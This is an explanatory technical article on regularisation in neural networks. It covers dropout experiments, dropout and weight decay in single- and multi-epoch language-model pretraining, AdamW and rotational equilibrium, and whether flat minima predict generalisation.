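The table gives test error in percent from the 2014 experiments. Some of the baselines come from other groups' papers, so the two networks in a row sometimes differ in more than dropout.

| Task | Without dropout | With dropout |
| --- | --- | --- |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 3.95 | 2.55 |
| Photographs, 10 classes (CIFAR10) | 14.98 | 12.61 |
| Photographs, 100 classes (CIFAR100) | 43.48 | 37.20 |
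| Speech sounds (TIMIT) | 23.4 | 21.8 |
| News topics (Reuters) | 31.05 | 29.62 |

The cleanest comparison trained one architecture on MNIST with different regularisers, each tuned on a validation set. An L2 penalty gave an error of 1.62%, and adding dropout reduced it to 1.25%. Dropout combined with a cap on the length of each unit's incoming weight vector gave the lowest error, 1.05%. The cap alone gave 1.35%, so it accounts for a good part of the improvement over L2 alone. A larger network with dropout and the cap reached 0.95% without needing early stopping, although it had more than 65 million weights and only 60,000 training images.

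A network with dropout typically took two to three times as long to train as the same network without it, because each example trains a different subnetwork and the updates are very noisy.

Srivastava and colleagues also varied the number of MNIST training images from 100 to 50,000. With 100 or 500 images, dropout did not help, because the network could memorise them despite the noise. As the training set grew, the benefit rose and then declined. They suggest that this decline and the small improvement on Reuters, which had more than 200,000 training articles, have the same cause, which is that overfitting is not a serious problem when there is enough data.

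### Training in a single pass

Large language models learn to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, from the ones before it. For years, developers had more text than their computing budgets let them train on. *No Train No Gain* (2023) notes that even the largest models typically trained for less than one epoch (one full pass through the data).

When a model trains for a single pass over its data, every batch is new to it, so the training loss on a batch, measured before the update, estimates the loss on new text. Memorising a passage does not lower the training loss later unless the passage recurs, so there is almost no generalisation gap for dropout to close. Dropout still slows learning, because it adds noise and disables some units.

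*Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025) traces the decline in dropout rates from 0.5 in 2012 to 0.1 in BERT, GPT-2 and T5, language models from 2018 to 2020. Meta did not report using dropout in its 2023 LLaMA models. To test whether leaving it out was right, Liu and colleagues trained BERT, which fills in masked words, and Pythia models with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, which predict the next token.

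Models trained without dropout had the lowest loss on held-out text. They were also better at telling grammatical from ungrammatical sentences and at answering questions about a passage, and marginally better at judging whether one sentence follows from another. A dropout rate of 0.15 did less harm than 0.3 on the 1.4-billion-parameter model, averaged over three runs, but still slowed learning and made it less stable. Using dropout only for the first 35% of training, which earlier work had recommended as a way to reduce underfitting, was also worse than using none.

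These models are small by current standards. The larger Pythia model also trained on batches of only four sequences, so its gradients were already noisy, and dropout may do less harm in runs with large batches. Still, the result held across two kinds of model. Liu and colleagues switched dropout back on when they fine-tuned BERT on the question-answering data, because that training passed over the data more than once.

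They also tested how easily they could edit facts stored in BERT. One editing method worked better on models trained without dropout, and another worked equally well on models trained with or without it. They suggest that dropout leads a network to store several independent copies of a fact. That would fit the co-adaptation explanation, but they did not observe the copies directly.

### Training on repeated data

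Computing power is now growing faster than the supply of text, so researchers have begun to study models that train on the same text many times. With ordinary training, these models overfit. Chen, Zhang and colleagues trained a 150-million-parameter model on 75 million tokens for 100 epochs in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026). The model's validation loss reached a minimum of 4.015 at epoch 16 and rose from then on. (The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct token, so when it falls by 0.1, that probability is typically about 10% higher.) In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026), the minimum came after roughly 9 to 14 epochs, and larger models reached it sooner.

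Dropout helps when a model trains on the same data many times. In *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on 3 billion tokens for 120 epochs. Without dropout, the model averaged 46.8% on six benchmarks. A dropout rate of 0.1 in the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, raised the average to 51.3%. Stronger weight decay raised it to 50.0%. Nearly half of dropout's improvement came from one benchmark, Lambada, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage. A rate of 0.3 also worked well, but 0.5 was too high.

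It also mattered where the noise was added. Dropout in the attention layers, which pass information between tokens, stopped the validation loss from rising but barely improved benchmark scores. In the run without dropout, validation loss began to rise after about 28 epochs, but benchmark scores declined only after about 84. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, likewise found that a rising validation loss need not mean worse benchmark results.

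Ni and colleagues compared ordinary language models with diffusion language models, which learn to restore randomly masked tokens. The masking resembles dropout applied to the input, and diffusion models overfit repeated data much later than ordinary models do. Ni and colleagues found that dropout and noisy inputs helped ordinary models, but not enough to match the diffusion models. Gao and colleagues, by contrast, found that an ordinary model with dropout beat the diffusion model, which averaged 48.1%.

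The strength of regularisation probably explains much of the disagreement. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) reproduced the diffusion model's advantage at the usual weight decay, with a loss of 3.60 against 3.88 for the ordinary model. With much stronger weight decay for both, the losses were 3.48 for the diffusion model and 3.42 for the ordinary one. The diffusion figure is an upper bound on that model's true loss, so the two models are about equal.

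Ordinary models can also use noisy inputs directly. Chen and colleagues masked 15% of the input tokens and lowered the best validation loss from 4.015 to 3.910. Replacing 15% with random tokens instead lowered it further, to 3.841, perhaps because the model must infer from context which tokens are wrong. In both cases the best epoch moved from 16 to 28, so the noise delayed overfitting but did not prevent it.

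The benefit is smaller when other regularisation is already strong. Xu and colleagues added a second loss on masked inputs to models with carefully tuned weight decay, training on 100 million tokens. The loss fell in every matched run, by about 0.006 for a model with 72 million parameters and by 0.030 (from 3.347 to 3.317) for one with 1.4 billion. They estimate that, with 200 to 400 million tokens, masking helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much data. The larger model also gained 10 points on a yes-or-no reading test, but this is weak evidence of better reading because it started at 45%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

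Averaging separately trained models also helps. In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, four averaged models had a loss 0.16 lower than one model of twice the width trained with the same compute, and late in training their loss rose less. This is consistent with the averaging explanation of dropout, but the evidence is indirect because dropout's subnetworks share weights and these models did not.

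Dropout has returned in at least one public benchmark for training on limited data, Slowrun. Its February 2026 baseline (qlabs-eng, 2026) uses a dropout rate of 0.1 and trains a model with 2.7 billion parameters on 100 million tokens, or 27 parameters per token.

Dropout therefore helps only when the model can overfit its data, which depends on the model's size and the number of epochs. Even then it may not help, as the smallest MNIST training sets show. Weight decay follows a similar pattern in *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025), where it gave ordinary models no benefit in one pass over 96 billion tokens, but removing it did severe damage over 96 passes through 1 billion. *One Epoch Is All You Need* (2019) had already proposed setting the dropout rate on this principle, with no dropout in the first epoch and a higher rate the more often the data repeat.

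## Weight decay in language-model pretraining

When developers began training language models in a single pass over the data, they stopped using dropout but kept weight decay. GPT-3, Llama and OLMo all used a strength of 0.1, which *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) describes as a kind of default. Most of the explanation for keeping weight decay is that it also affects how fast a network learns, through a mechanism that the two-weight regression did not have. Preventing overfitting explains little, because a single pass leaves almost no generalisation gap to close.

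### From the L2 penalty to AdamW

Under plain gradient descent, an L2 penalty and weight decay are the same thing. A penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$ has the gradient $\lambda w$, so a step on the penalised loss is

$$w \leftarrow w-\eta\,(\nabla L(w)+\lambda w)=(1-\eta\lambda)\,w-\eta\nabla L(w)$$

Every weight shrinks by the fraction $\eta\lambda$ and also takes its ordinary gradient step.

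Adam, the optimiser used to train most language models of the past decade, breaks this equivalence. For each weight, it keeps running averages of recent gradients, $m$, and of their squares, $v$, and moves the weight by $\eta\, m/\sqrt{v}$. Dividing by $\sqrt{v}$ gives all weights steps of roughly similar size, whether their gradients are large or small. If the loss contains an L2 penalty, its gradient is also divided by $\sqrt{v}$, so weights with large gradients shrink less.

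Suppose two weights both equal 1, their typical gradients are 1 and 0.01, and the penalty has strength 0.001. The penalty then shrinks the first weight by about $0.001\eta$ per step and the second by about $0.1\eta$, a hundred times as much.

AdamW, which Loshchilov and Hutter proposed, leaves the penalty out of the loss and shrinks the weights separately:

$$w \leftarrow w-\eta\left(\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\varepsilon}+\lambda w\right)$$

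The hats mark a correction for averages that start at zero, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Both weights in the example now lose the same fraction, $\eta\lambda$, at every step.

### Weights whose size has no effect

A normalisation layer rescales a list of numbers to a standard overall size. If another layer feeds directly into it, doubling all of that layer's weights doubles its outputs, and the normalisation cancels the doubling. The network's function then depends only on the direction of that layer's weight vector. Researchers call such weights scale-invariant.

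Because of scale invariance, lengthening the vector does not change the loss, so the gradient is perpendicular to the vector. Halving the vector's length also doubles the gradient, because a step of a given size turns a short vector further than a long one.

If a weight vector has length 10, a perpendicular step of length 0.1 turns it by 0.01 radians and, by Pythagoras, lengthens it to 10.0005. If the vector had length 5, the same step would turn it by 0.02 radians. Shrinking the weights leaves the function unchanged but makes the next step turn the vector further. The effective learning rate measures this effect. Under Adam, where the size of a step hardly depends on the size of the gradient, it is proportional to $\eta/\lVert w\rVert$. Under plain gradient descent it is proportional to $\eta/\lVert w\rVert^2$, because the gradient also grows as the vector shrinks.

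Without weight decay, each step perpendicular to the weight vector makes the vector slightly longer, which gradually lowers the effective learning rate, whatever the schedule. Weight decay counteracts this by shrinking the vector.

Scale invariance limits what weight decay can do as a penalty. In the regression, weight decay favoured functions with small coefficients, but a scale-invariant layer can compute the same functions whatever the length of its weight vector, so penalising length rules none of them out. The explanation of grokking, in which weight decay favours whichever mechanism needs less weight, also does not carry over directly to such layers, because scaling up their weights does not make the network more confident.

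Transformers are only approximately scale-invariant. In models like Llama, the normalisation comes before the weight matrices, and each block adds its output to a running total before the next normalisation. Normalisation layers also have scale vectors, trainable numbers that multiply the normalised values. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Negligible in Size, Significant in Effect*, count about 80,000 of these numbers in a billion-parameter Llama model. Removing the scale vectors from a 120-million-parameter model raised its final loss by 0.028, or by 0.015 after they retuned the learning rate.

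Whether to decay the scale vectors depends on what follows them. In a Gemma model with 500 million parameters, decay helped when applied to scale vectors that feed directly into a weight matrix and hurt when applied to the others. A matrix can compensate for any change in the scale vector before it, so decaying that vector does not limit the functions the model can represent. The other scale vectors set the size of a block's output, and shrinking them weakens the block.

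### The balance between growth and decay

Updates lengthen a weight vector and weight decay shortens it, so its length settles where the two effects cancel. In *Rotational Equilibrium*, Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2023) calculate this balance for several optimisers. They assume that noise dominates the gradients, which makes the updates a random walk whose steps are on average perpendicular to the weights.

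For AdamW without momentum, the derivation is short. If the vector contains $C$ weights and Adam moves each by about $\eta$, an update has length $\eta\sqrt{C}$. One step of decay and update changes the squared length to

$$(1-\eta\lambda)^2\lVert w\rVert^2+\eta^2 C$$

Because $\eta\lambda$ is tiny, $(1-\eta\lambda)^2$ is very nearly $1-2\eta\lambda$. The length stops changing when the loss from decay, $2\eta\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$, equals the gain from the update, $\eta^2C$, which gives

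$$\lVert w\rVert=\sqrt{\frac{\eta C}{2\lambda}}$$

At that length, one update turns the vector by an angle of about

$$\frac{\eta\sqrt{C}}{\lVert w\rVert}=\sqrt{2\eta\lambda}$$

Neither the size of the gradients nor the number of weights appears in the result, so all layers turn at the same rate.

With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay of 0.1, the angle is 0.0077 radians (a bit under half a degree) per step, and the typical weight has a size of about 0.04. Each step also removes a fraction $\eta\lambda$, or 0.003%, of every earlier update, so 37% of an update is left after $1/\eta\lambda$ steps, or about 33,000. The weights are in effect a moving average over roughly the last 33,000 updates. Under the random-walk assumption, a weight vector points about 68 degrees away from its direction 33,000 steps earlier.

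Momentum reduces the angle the vector turns at each step. Adam's average $m$ spreads each gradient over several steps, which at the usual setting of 0.9 multiplies the angle by 0.23, to 0.0018 radians. But successive steps then point in similar directions, so the vector turns just as far over thousands of steps.

Kosson and colleagues tested the prediction by measuring rotation in an image classifier and in a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 with extra normalisation. The scale-invariant layers converged to the predicted angle, and layers of an ordinary GPT-2 often came close. They also replaced weight decay with a rule that keeps each weight vector's length fixed and rotates it by the predicted angle on average. This rule recovered the benefit of weight decay in GPT-2, which reached a loss of 3.18 on web text with either method and 3.21 with neither.

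The rule failed at first on a small translation model, which scored 20.0 on BLEU, the standard measure, compared with 34.6 for the original. The original decay was so weak that training ended long before the weights reached equilibrium. Light tuning brought the score back to 34.7. The equilibrium formulas describe only runs that are long compared with $1/\eta\lambda$.

The derivation also suggests why AdamW does better than Adam with an L2 penalty. When the penalty is part of the loss, the equilibrium angle depends on gradient size, which differs between layers. Kosson and colleagues found that some layers of an image classifier trained this way turned about 30 times as fast as others. Since the angle grows with the square root of the learning rate, this is like giving the layers learning rates that differ by a factor of about a thousand. AdamW was about half a percentage point more accurate,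 and forcing all layers to turn at the same rate under the L2 penalty roughly closed the gap.

### A single pass over the text

These results concern the speed of learning, but weight decay also improves generalisation in image classifiers trained for many passes over the data. *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* (2024), by D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues, examines many-pass and near-single-pass training separately.

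The image experiments used a standard classifier, ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR10 and a reduced version of ImageNet. Several CIFAR10 runs ended with the same training loss and weight norm, and therefore the same penalised loss, but different test errors. The runs differed in their early learning rate, and a large early rate gave the lowest test error. A small norm at the end of training therefore cannot explain the difference in test error.

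They propose a different mechanism, in which weight decay maintains an implicit regularisation that comes from the noise of sampling small batches. Without decay, a classifier with perfect training accuracy keeps scaling up its outputs, so its loss and gradients approach zero and the noise disappears. Weight decay prevents this scaling, so with a large learning rate the noise persists. They conjecture that the noise then acts like a penalty on how strongly the network's outputs respond to changes in its weights, with a strength set by the product $\eta\lambda$. In their sweeps, this sensitivity fell steadily as $\eta\lambda$ rose, and test error was lowest at an intermediate value.

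The language-model experiments used a GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, trained for 50,000 steps at weight decay values of 0, 0.1 and 0.3. The generalisation gap was close to zero even without decay, but decay still lowered the final training loss. The loss was higher with decay for much of the run and became lower only towards the end.

D'Angelo and colleagues attribute both effects to the effective learning rate. Decay keeps the norm of the weights small, so each update changes their direction more. Larger changes speed up progress but add noise, which hides the progress until the learning-rate schedule reduces it. To test this, they trained without decay and raised the learning rate at each step to match the effective learning rate of the runs with decay. The loss followed the same curve throughout. For this model, a suitable learning-rate schedule could replace weight decay completely.

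That held only with 32-bit numbers. Language models usually train in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that uses 7 bits for a number's fraction, compared with 23 in the 32-bit format. In bfloat16, the matched runs diverged partway through training. In a second set of runs with longer text passages and a learning rate of 0.001, all three runs without decay diverged, while those with decay stayed stable. A lower learning rate also prevented the divergence but slowed training.

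Their abstract says weight decay is "never useful as an explicit regularizer", but the closing section softens this to "seldom". They also acknowledge that they ran no truly large experiments.

An ablation in *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* is a useful test of these claims because its models had a billion parameters. In one pass over 96 billion tokens, the ordinary model converged faster without decay. This agrees with D'Angelo and colleagues on early training, but the ablation showed no late benefit from decay to make up for the slower start.

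Differences in run length may explain much of the disagreement. The GPT-2 in the earlier study processed about 26 tokens per parameter, and the model in the ablation processed 96. Han and colleagues compared several strengths of decay in billion-parameter models and found the lowest pretraining loss at a decay of 0.6 with 20 tokens per parameter, and at 0.1 with 140. Changing the decay below 0.1 hardly affected the loss. If the weights are a moving average of past updates, a longer run can average over more steps, which calls for weaker decay. The late benefit is also small where it occurs, so a different learning rate could easily hide it. It was about 0.02 in an earlier comparison of AdamW with Adam by DeepMind researchers, as D'Angelo and colleagues report, and 0.03 in Kosson and colleagues' GPT-2.

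The ablation supports the point about numerical stability. Without decay, the norm of the weights grew in every run. Bfloat16 can represent only whole numbers between 128 and 256, so if a model's logits drift into that range, rounding removes small differences between candidate tokens.

### Many passes over the same text

In the same ablation's runs of 96 epochs on 1 billion tokens, removing weight decay made the ordinary model's loss on new text and its benchmark scores much worse. This is much harder to reconcile with the claim that weight decay is never an explicit regulariser. D'Angelo and colleagues had tested repeated data only on image classifiers. The ablation does not show whether decay helped through smaller weights, persistent noise or both. Removing decay hardly affected a diffusion model trained on the same repeated text, though that model still ended slightly better with decay.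 Xu and colleagues suggest that the diffusion model's random masking already works as a regulariser.

Strong weight decay is most useful when text is scarce but computing power is plentiful. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models of four sizes on 200 million tokens. When they fixed decay at 0.1 and tuned only the learning rate and number of epochs for each size, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. They then tuned the decay as well. The table's last column gives the time scale, $1/\eta\lambda$, that their settings imply.

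| Parameters | Best decay | Learning rate | Epochs | Time scale (steps) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 150 million | 0.8 | 0.003 | 16 | 420 |
| 300 million | 1.6 | 0.003 | 16 | 210 |
| 600 million | 3.2 | 0.001 | 8 | 310 |
| 1.4 billion | 3.2 | 0.001 | 8 | 310 |

At the two larger sizes the best decay was 32 times the usual value. A decay of 0.1 at the same learning rate would have given a time scale of 10,000 steps. With the tuned settings, larger models were always better, and the loss closely followed

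$$\frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}}+3.43$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters in billions. This is the same pattern that Nakkiran and colleagues proved for linear regression, where the best L2 penalty removes the peak in double descent.

The result is also evidence about whether strong decay works only through the effective learning rate. Tuning the learning rate at a decay of 0.1 did not prevent overfitting, so a better peak learning rate is not a substitute for strong decay. A specially shaped schedule might still be, as it was for D'Angelo and colleagues' single-pass GPT-2. Running their matching experiment on repeated text would settle the question.

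Kim and colleagues averaged the predictions of several separately trained models and found that the average did better when each model was trained with less weight decay and for more epochs than is best for a model used alone. These settings lowered the estimated loss for an unlimited number of models from 3.34 to 3.27. Each model overfits more, but averaging cancels part of the error.

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, measured how much overfitting strong decay prevents. They trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters for up to 16 epochs, then fitted a formula for the final loss. It starts from the loss expected if every repeated token were new, and adds a cost of

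$$P\,R\,\frac{N}{U}$$

Here $R$ is the number of epochs after the first, $N$ the number of parameters, $U$ the number of different training tokens and $P$ a fitted constant. Raising the decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut $P$ by about 70%. By this formula, eight epochs at a decay of 1.0 cause about as much overfitting as three at 0.1.

According to their fit, strong decay beats the usual setting only above a certain amount of compute. They used the same learning rate at both strengths, so their estimate of this threshold includes any effect of the faster rotation that stronger decay causes.

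The most recent work, *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (Min, 2026), qualifies the case for very strong decay. It trained models with 153 million to 1.5 billion parameters repeatedly on 1 billion tokens, tuning the learning rate, decay and number of epochs for every batch size. The best batch size was about 64 sequences, compared with 512 to 2,048 in published training runs of similar models. For the largest model, using the best batch size instead of 512 sequences lowered the loss from 3.124 to 2.977.

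With batches of 64 sequences, a decay of 0.3 was best after one epoch and remained best until the model stopped improving. Tuning the decay mattered more with large batches or less data. Small batches make gradients noisier, and Min thinks the noise probably acts as a regulariser, much as D'Angelo and colleagues proposed for image classifiers. The losses late in training support this, since the 512-sequence run had a lower training loss than the 64-sequence run but a higher validation loss. At 16 sequences, however, the model fitted the training text even better and did worse on new text, perhaps because it took four times as many steps per epoch.

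Other kinds of regularisation partly replaced the noise. Min cut the documents into new sequences at every epoch and applied decay to the embeddings, the vectors that represent individual tokens. At a batch size of 64 sequences, re-cutting the documents lowered the loss from 2.977 to 2.971, and embedding decay lowered it to 2.951. Sharing one set of embeddings between input and output had no effect by itself, but together with embedding decay it lowered the loss to 2.946. With all three changes, the best batch size for the two smaller models rose from 64 to 128, as one would expect if the models needed less noise.

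The best strength of weight decay therefore depends on what else is regularising the model. The value of 3.2 was found with 200 million tokens and a fixed batch size, so it may not suit other training runs that repeat data.

### Weight decay and later fine-tuning

In all these comparisons, researchers chose the decay that gave the lowest pretraining loss, but developers nearly always train a language model further before releasing it. Han and colleagues asked whether decay during pretraining affects how well a model adapts to new training, a property known as plasticity. They pretrained Llama-2 and OLMo-2 models with different strengths of decay and fine-tuned each on twelve tasks. Six tasks required step-by-step reasoning, five tested language understanding and common sense, and one trained the model to avoid harmful answers.

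The table compares the weight decay that gave the lowest pretraining loss with the one that gave the best average result after fine-tuning on the reasoning tasks.

| Model | Tokens per parameter | Best decay, pretraining loss | Best decay, after fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
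| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In four of the five groups, the model that did best after fine-tuning was not the best before it. In the last row, a developer who chose the model with the lowest pretraining loss would have kept the default weight decay of 0.1 and ended up with a weaker final model.

A model's score after fine-tuning depends on what it already knew as well as how readily it learned, so the score is an imperfect measure of plasticity. Prior knowledge is a less likely explanation when the model that scored better after fine-tuning had the higher pretraining loss. Han and colleagues found that stronger weight decay reduced overfitting and made categories easier to separate in the model's internal representations, and they suggest that these changes help the model adapt. The largest model they tested had 4 billion parameters, and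 the best decay value was lower in the longer training run, so values near 1.0 may be too high for commercial models, which train on far more text per parameter.

A model that adapts more readily to fine-tuning might also adapt more readily to a flawed reward, so greater plasticity does not necessarily protect against the exploitation of proxy objectives. These experiments used supervised examples and did not test this possibility.

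### Reducing decay during training

Most training runs keep $\lambda$ constant while the learning rate falls. The equilibrium length, $\sqrt{\eta C/2\lambda}$, then falls as well, and the weights shrink throughout the later part of training. Apte (2026), in *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better*, proposes to reduce the decay in step with the learning rate by replacing $\lambda$ with

$$\lambda\,\frac{\eta}{\eta_{\max}}$$

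where $\eta_{\max}$ is the peak learning rate. Substituting this into the equilibrium formula cancels $\eta$ and leaves a constant length of $\sqrt{\eta_{\max}C/2\lambda}$. Apte credits Defazio with the same rule, which Defazio had introduced to stop gradients from growing late in training.

Apte's own argument is that constant decay pulls training away from the minimum of the loss. For a single weight with curvature $a$ and a best value $c$, gradient descent with constant decay ends at

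$$\frac{a}{a+\lambda}\,c$$

This is the fraction that an L2 penalty kept in the two-weight regression. With a curvature of 0.1 and a decay of 0.1, the weight gets only halfway to its best value, $c$. If the decay shrinks with the learning rate, the pull towards zero disappears and the weight can reach $c$. Apte proves a version of this for plain gradient descent and for Muon, an optimiser whose updates to a weight matrix have the same size in every direction they affect. Under Muon, constant decay also caps the norm of the weight matrices.

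The experiments used the Muon optimiser to train mixture-of-experts models, in which only some of the parameters process each token. The models had 72 to 930 million parameters and were trained on about 600 tokens per active parameter. With the new rule, the largest model reached a validation loss of 2.675 in 264,000 steps, about 30% fewer than the 374,000 it needed with constant decay. The reduction generally grew with model size.

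In that run the learning rate fell from 0.0048 to a tenth of that, with $\lambda$ set to 0.1. The time scale of decay was about 2,100 steps at the peak learning rate. By the end it would be 21,000 steps under constant decay and 210,000 under Apte's rule, so the new rule applies almost no decay late in training.

The proof may not explain the saving. It concerns training that continues forever with a learning rate that falls to zero, whereas the real runs stopped with the learning rate at a tenth of its peak. The new rule also changes the effective learning rate. When the learning rate falls to a tenth, the equilibrium angle per step falls to about a third under constant decay but to a tenth under the new rule. Both arms used identical settings, so the comparison does not show whether a steeper learning-rate schedule with constant decay would have done as well. D'Angelo and colleagues' matching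 experiment suggests such a schedule might recover at least part of the saving.

The rule is also designed for training where overfitting is unlikely. With repeated data, overfitting gets worse as the number of epochs grows, so a rule that almost switches off weight decay towards the end of training could do so when decay is most useful.

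## Flat minima, sharpness-aware training and the limit set by the learning rate

D'Angelo and colleagues conjectured that the noise that weight decay preserves penalises networks whose outputs respond strongly to changes in their weights. The idea that less sensitive networks generalise better is much older, and researchers usually express it by saying that flat minima of the training loss generalise better than sharp ones.

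The Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives, has one row and one column for each weight. At a minimum, where the gradient is zero, moving the weights by a small vector $\Delta$ raises the loss by about

$$\tfrac12\,\Delta^{\top}H\Delta$$

In the two-weight regression, $H$ is diagonal, with eigenvalues 10 and 0.1. Sharpness usually means the largest eigenvalue, here 10. Some researchers instead use the trace, the sum of the eigenvalues, which reflects the effect of moving in a random direction. Others use the largest rise in loss within a set distance of the minimum. A network with a billion weights has a billion eigenvalues, so any single number leaves out a lot.

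### Why flat minima might generalise

In 1997 Hochreiter and Schmidhuber defined a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space where the error stays roughly constant. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) outlines their argument that weights in a flat region need less precision, so the network can be described in fewer bits. If a rise of 0.05 in the regression's loss is acceptable, the steep weight must be within 0.1 of its best value but the flat one only within 1, so the flat weight takes about 3.3 fewer bits to describe. These savings add up over millions of weights, and the compression bound that Wilson uses sets a lower limit on how large the gap between training and test error can be when the network has a shorter description.

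Picturing the loss on new data as a slightly shifted copy of the training loss is not enough to show that flatness helps, because the shift may be larger in flat directions. If every weight's best value shifted by 0.1, the steep direction would add 0.05 to the loss on new data and the flat one would add 0.0005. In the regression, however, sampling noise moves the estimate of the flat weight ten times as far as that of the steep one, so the two directions add the same amount to the expected loss.

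Keskar and colleagues added experimental support for the idea in 2016, when they found that training with large batches led to sharper minima and higher test error than training with small batches.

### Different sharpness for the same function

Dinh and colleagues objected that sharpness depends on how a network's weights are scaled as well as on the function it computes. Take a network with one hidden unit, which passes on positive inputs and outputs zero for negative ones. Its two weights multiply, and it should output 1 for an input of 1. The loss is

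$$L=\tfrac12\,(w_1w_2-1)^2$$

Any two positive weights whose product is 1 fit the data exactly and define the same function. At such a point the Hessian has eigenvalues 0 and $w_1^2+w_2^2$, so the sharpness is 2 at (1, 1) and about 100 at (10, 0.1), although both settings generalise equally well.

Dinh and colleagues prove that, in networks of such units, rescaling can turn any minimum with a non-zero Hessian into an equivalent setting with arbitrarily large sharpness. Under Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's definition, by contrast, every minimum counts as infinitely flat, because the equivalent settings form a region of infinite volume.

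This does not show that flat minima generalise badly, or that training ends up at lopsided settings like (10, 0.1). In the example, rescaling can't bring the sharpness below 2, so a low value still gives some information about the function, though a high value may reflect only the scale of the weights.

Scale-invariant layers cause a similar problem, because halving the length of their weight vectors quadruples the curvature. Weight decay can therefore make such a layer look sharper without changing the function it computes.

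Later measures account for the size of the weights. Adaptive sharpness, which Kwon and colleagues introduced in 2021, measures how much the loss can rise when each weight changes in proportion to its size. In the example, increasing both weights by 1% raises the loss by 0.0002 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). Adding 0.01 to both weights raises it by 0.0002 at (1, 1) but by 0.005 at (10, 0.1).

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, show that adaptive sharpness stays the same under the main rescalings possible in modern image networks. But a classifier that already fits its training data can lower both its loss and its adaptive sharpness just by scaling up its outputs, so they also measured sharpness with the outputs normalised to a standard size.

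### How well sharpness predicts generalisation

Sharpness looked promising as a predictor of generalisation in the largest early comparison, *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019). Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues trained 2,187 image classifiers on CIFAR10, one for every combination of three values for each of seven settings, such as depth, learning rate and dropout. They trained the networks to about the same low training loss, then tested how well about 40 measures ranked them by generalisation gap.

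The table gives rank correlations, which are 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for an uninformative one. The second column averages over comparisons in which only one setting changed. The path norm combines the weights along every route from input to output.

| Measure | All networks | One setting changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sharpness, adjusted for weight size | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Sharpness | 0.40 | 0.40 |
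| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Norm of the weights | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Number of weights | −0.18 | −0.15 |
| Bound based on spectral norms | −0.54 | −0.43 |
| Depth only (hypothetical) | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| True gap plus a little noise | 0.71 | 0.49 |

A correlation of 0.48 means that the measure orders about 74% of pairs correctly. The second column matters because a measure that identified only a network's depth, shown in the depth row, would do almost as well overall as plain sharpness but would fail whenever something else changed. Sharpness did well on changes in learning rate (0.72) and depth (0.82), but its correlation on changes in dropout was −0.36, which means it ordered most of those pairs incorrectly.

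Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) argue in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* that averages hide such failures, and that a good theory should hold under every change tested. They compared 24 measures on more than 1.6 million pairs of experiments. Every measure had at least one kind of change for which it always predicted the wrong direction.

Andriushchenko and colleagues then tested adaptive sharpness on larger models. Across 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, with test errors from 22% to 37%, the correlation between sharpness and test error was near zero or negative, depending on whether they normalised the outputs. They also measured 72 versions of CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, most of them fine-tuned on ImageNet. The flatter versions did consistently worse on different kinds of images, such as sketches. Among 50 copies of BERT fine-tuned with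 different random seeds, the correlation never exceeded 0.04, even on a test where their error rates ranged from 45% to 95%.

Model size and data alone don't explain the disagreement with Jiang and colleagues. Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 convolutional networks on CIFAR10 and found a strong correlation between sharpness and generalisation among those with the same data augmentation. Across all 200, the correlation was 0.30 with one version of the sharpness measure and −0.36 with another. Sharpness fell as the learning rate rose, whether or not the higher rate helped. A higher rate often helps a network trained from scratch on small images. But when CLIP is fine-tuned, a high rate damages features that the model learned from far more data, so the flatter model performs worse.

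They also use a simple linear model, in which each coefficient is the product of two weights, to show that the right measure of sharpness depends on the data. In this model, one form of average sharpness equals the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, and the corresponding worst-case sharpness equals the largest absolute value. The average measure is a good guide when few inputs matter, while the worst-case measure suits problems where many inputs matter about equally.

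Other properties of trained weights are no more reliable than sharpness as predictors of generalisation. In *Position*, Zhang and Louis (2025) found that cutting Adam's learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 raised the path norm of a classifier trained on small datasets from about 0.1 to more than 100,000, while its test error barely changed. Sharpness is therefore useful for comparing networks trained in similar ways, but it is a poor general explanation of why networks generalise.

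### The stability limit

The close link between sharpness and learning rate has a simple origin. Suppose the loss along one direction is $\frac12 h x^2$, where $x$ is the distance from the minimum and $h$ the curvature. The gradient is $hx$, so one step of gradient descent gives

$$x\leftarrow x-\eta h x=(1-\eta h)\,x$$

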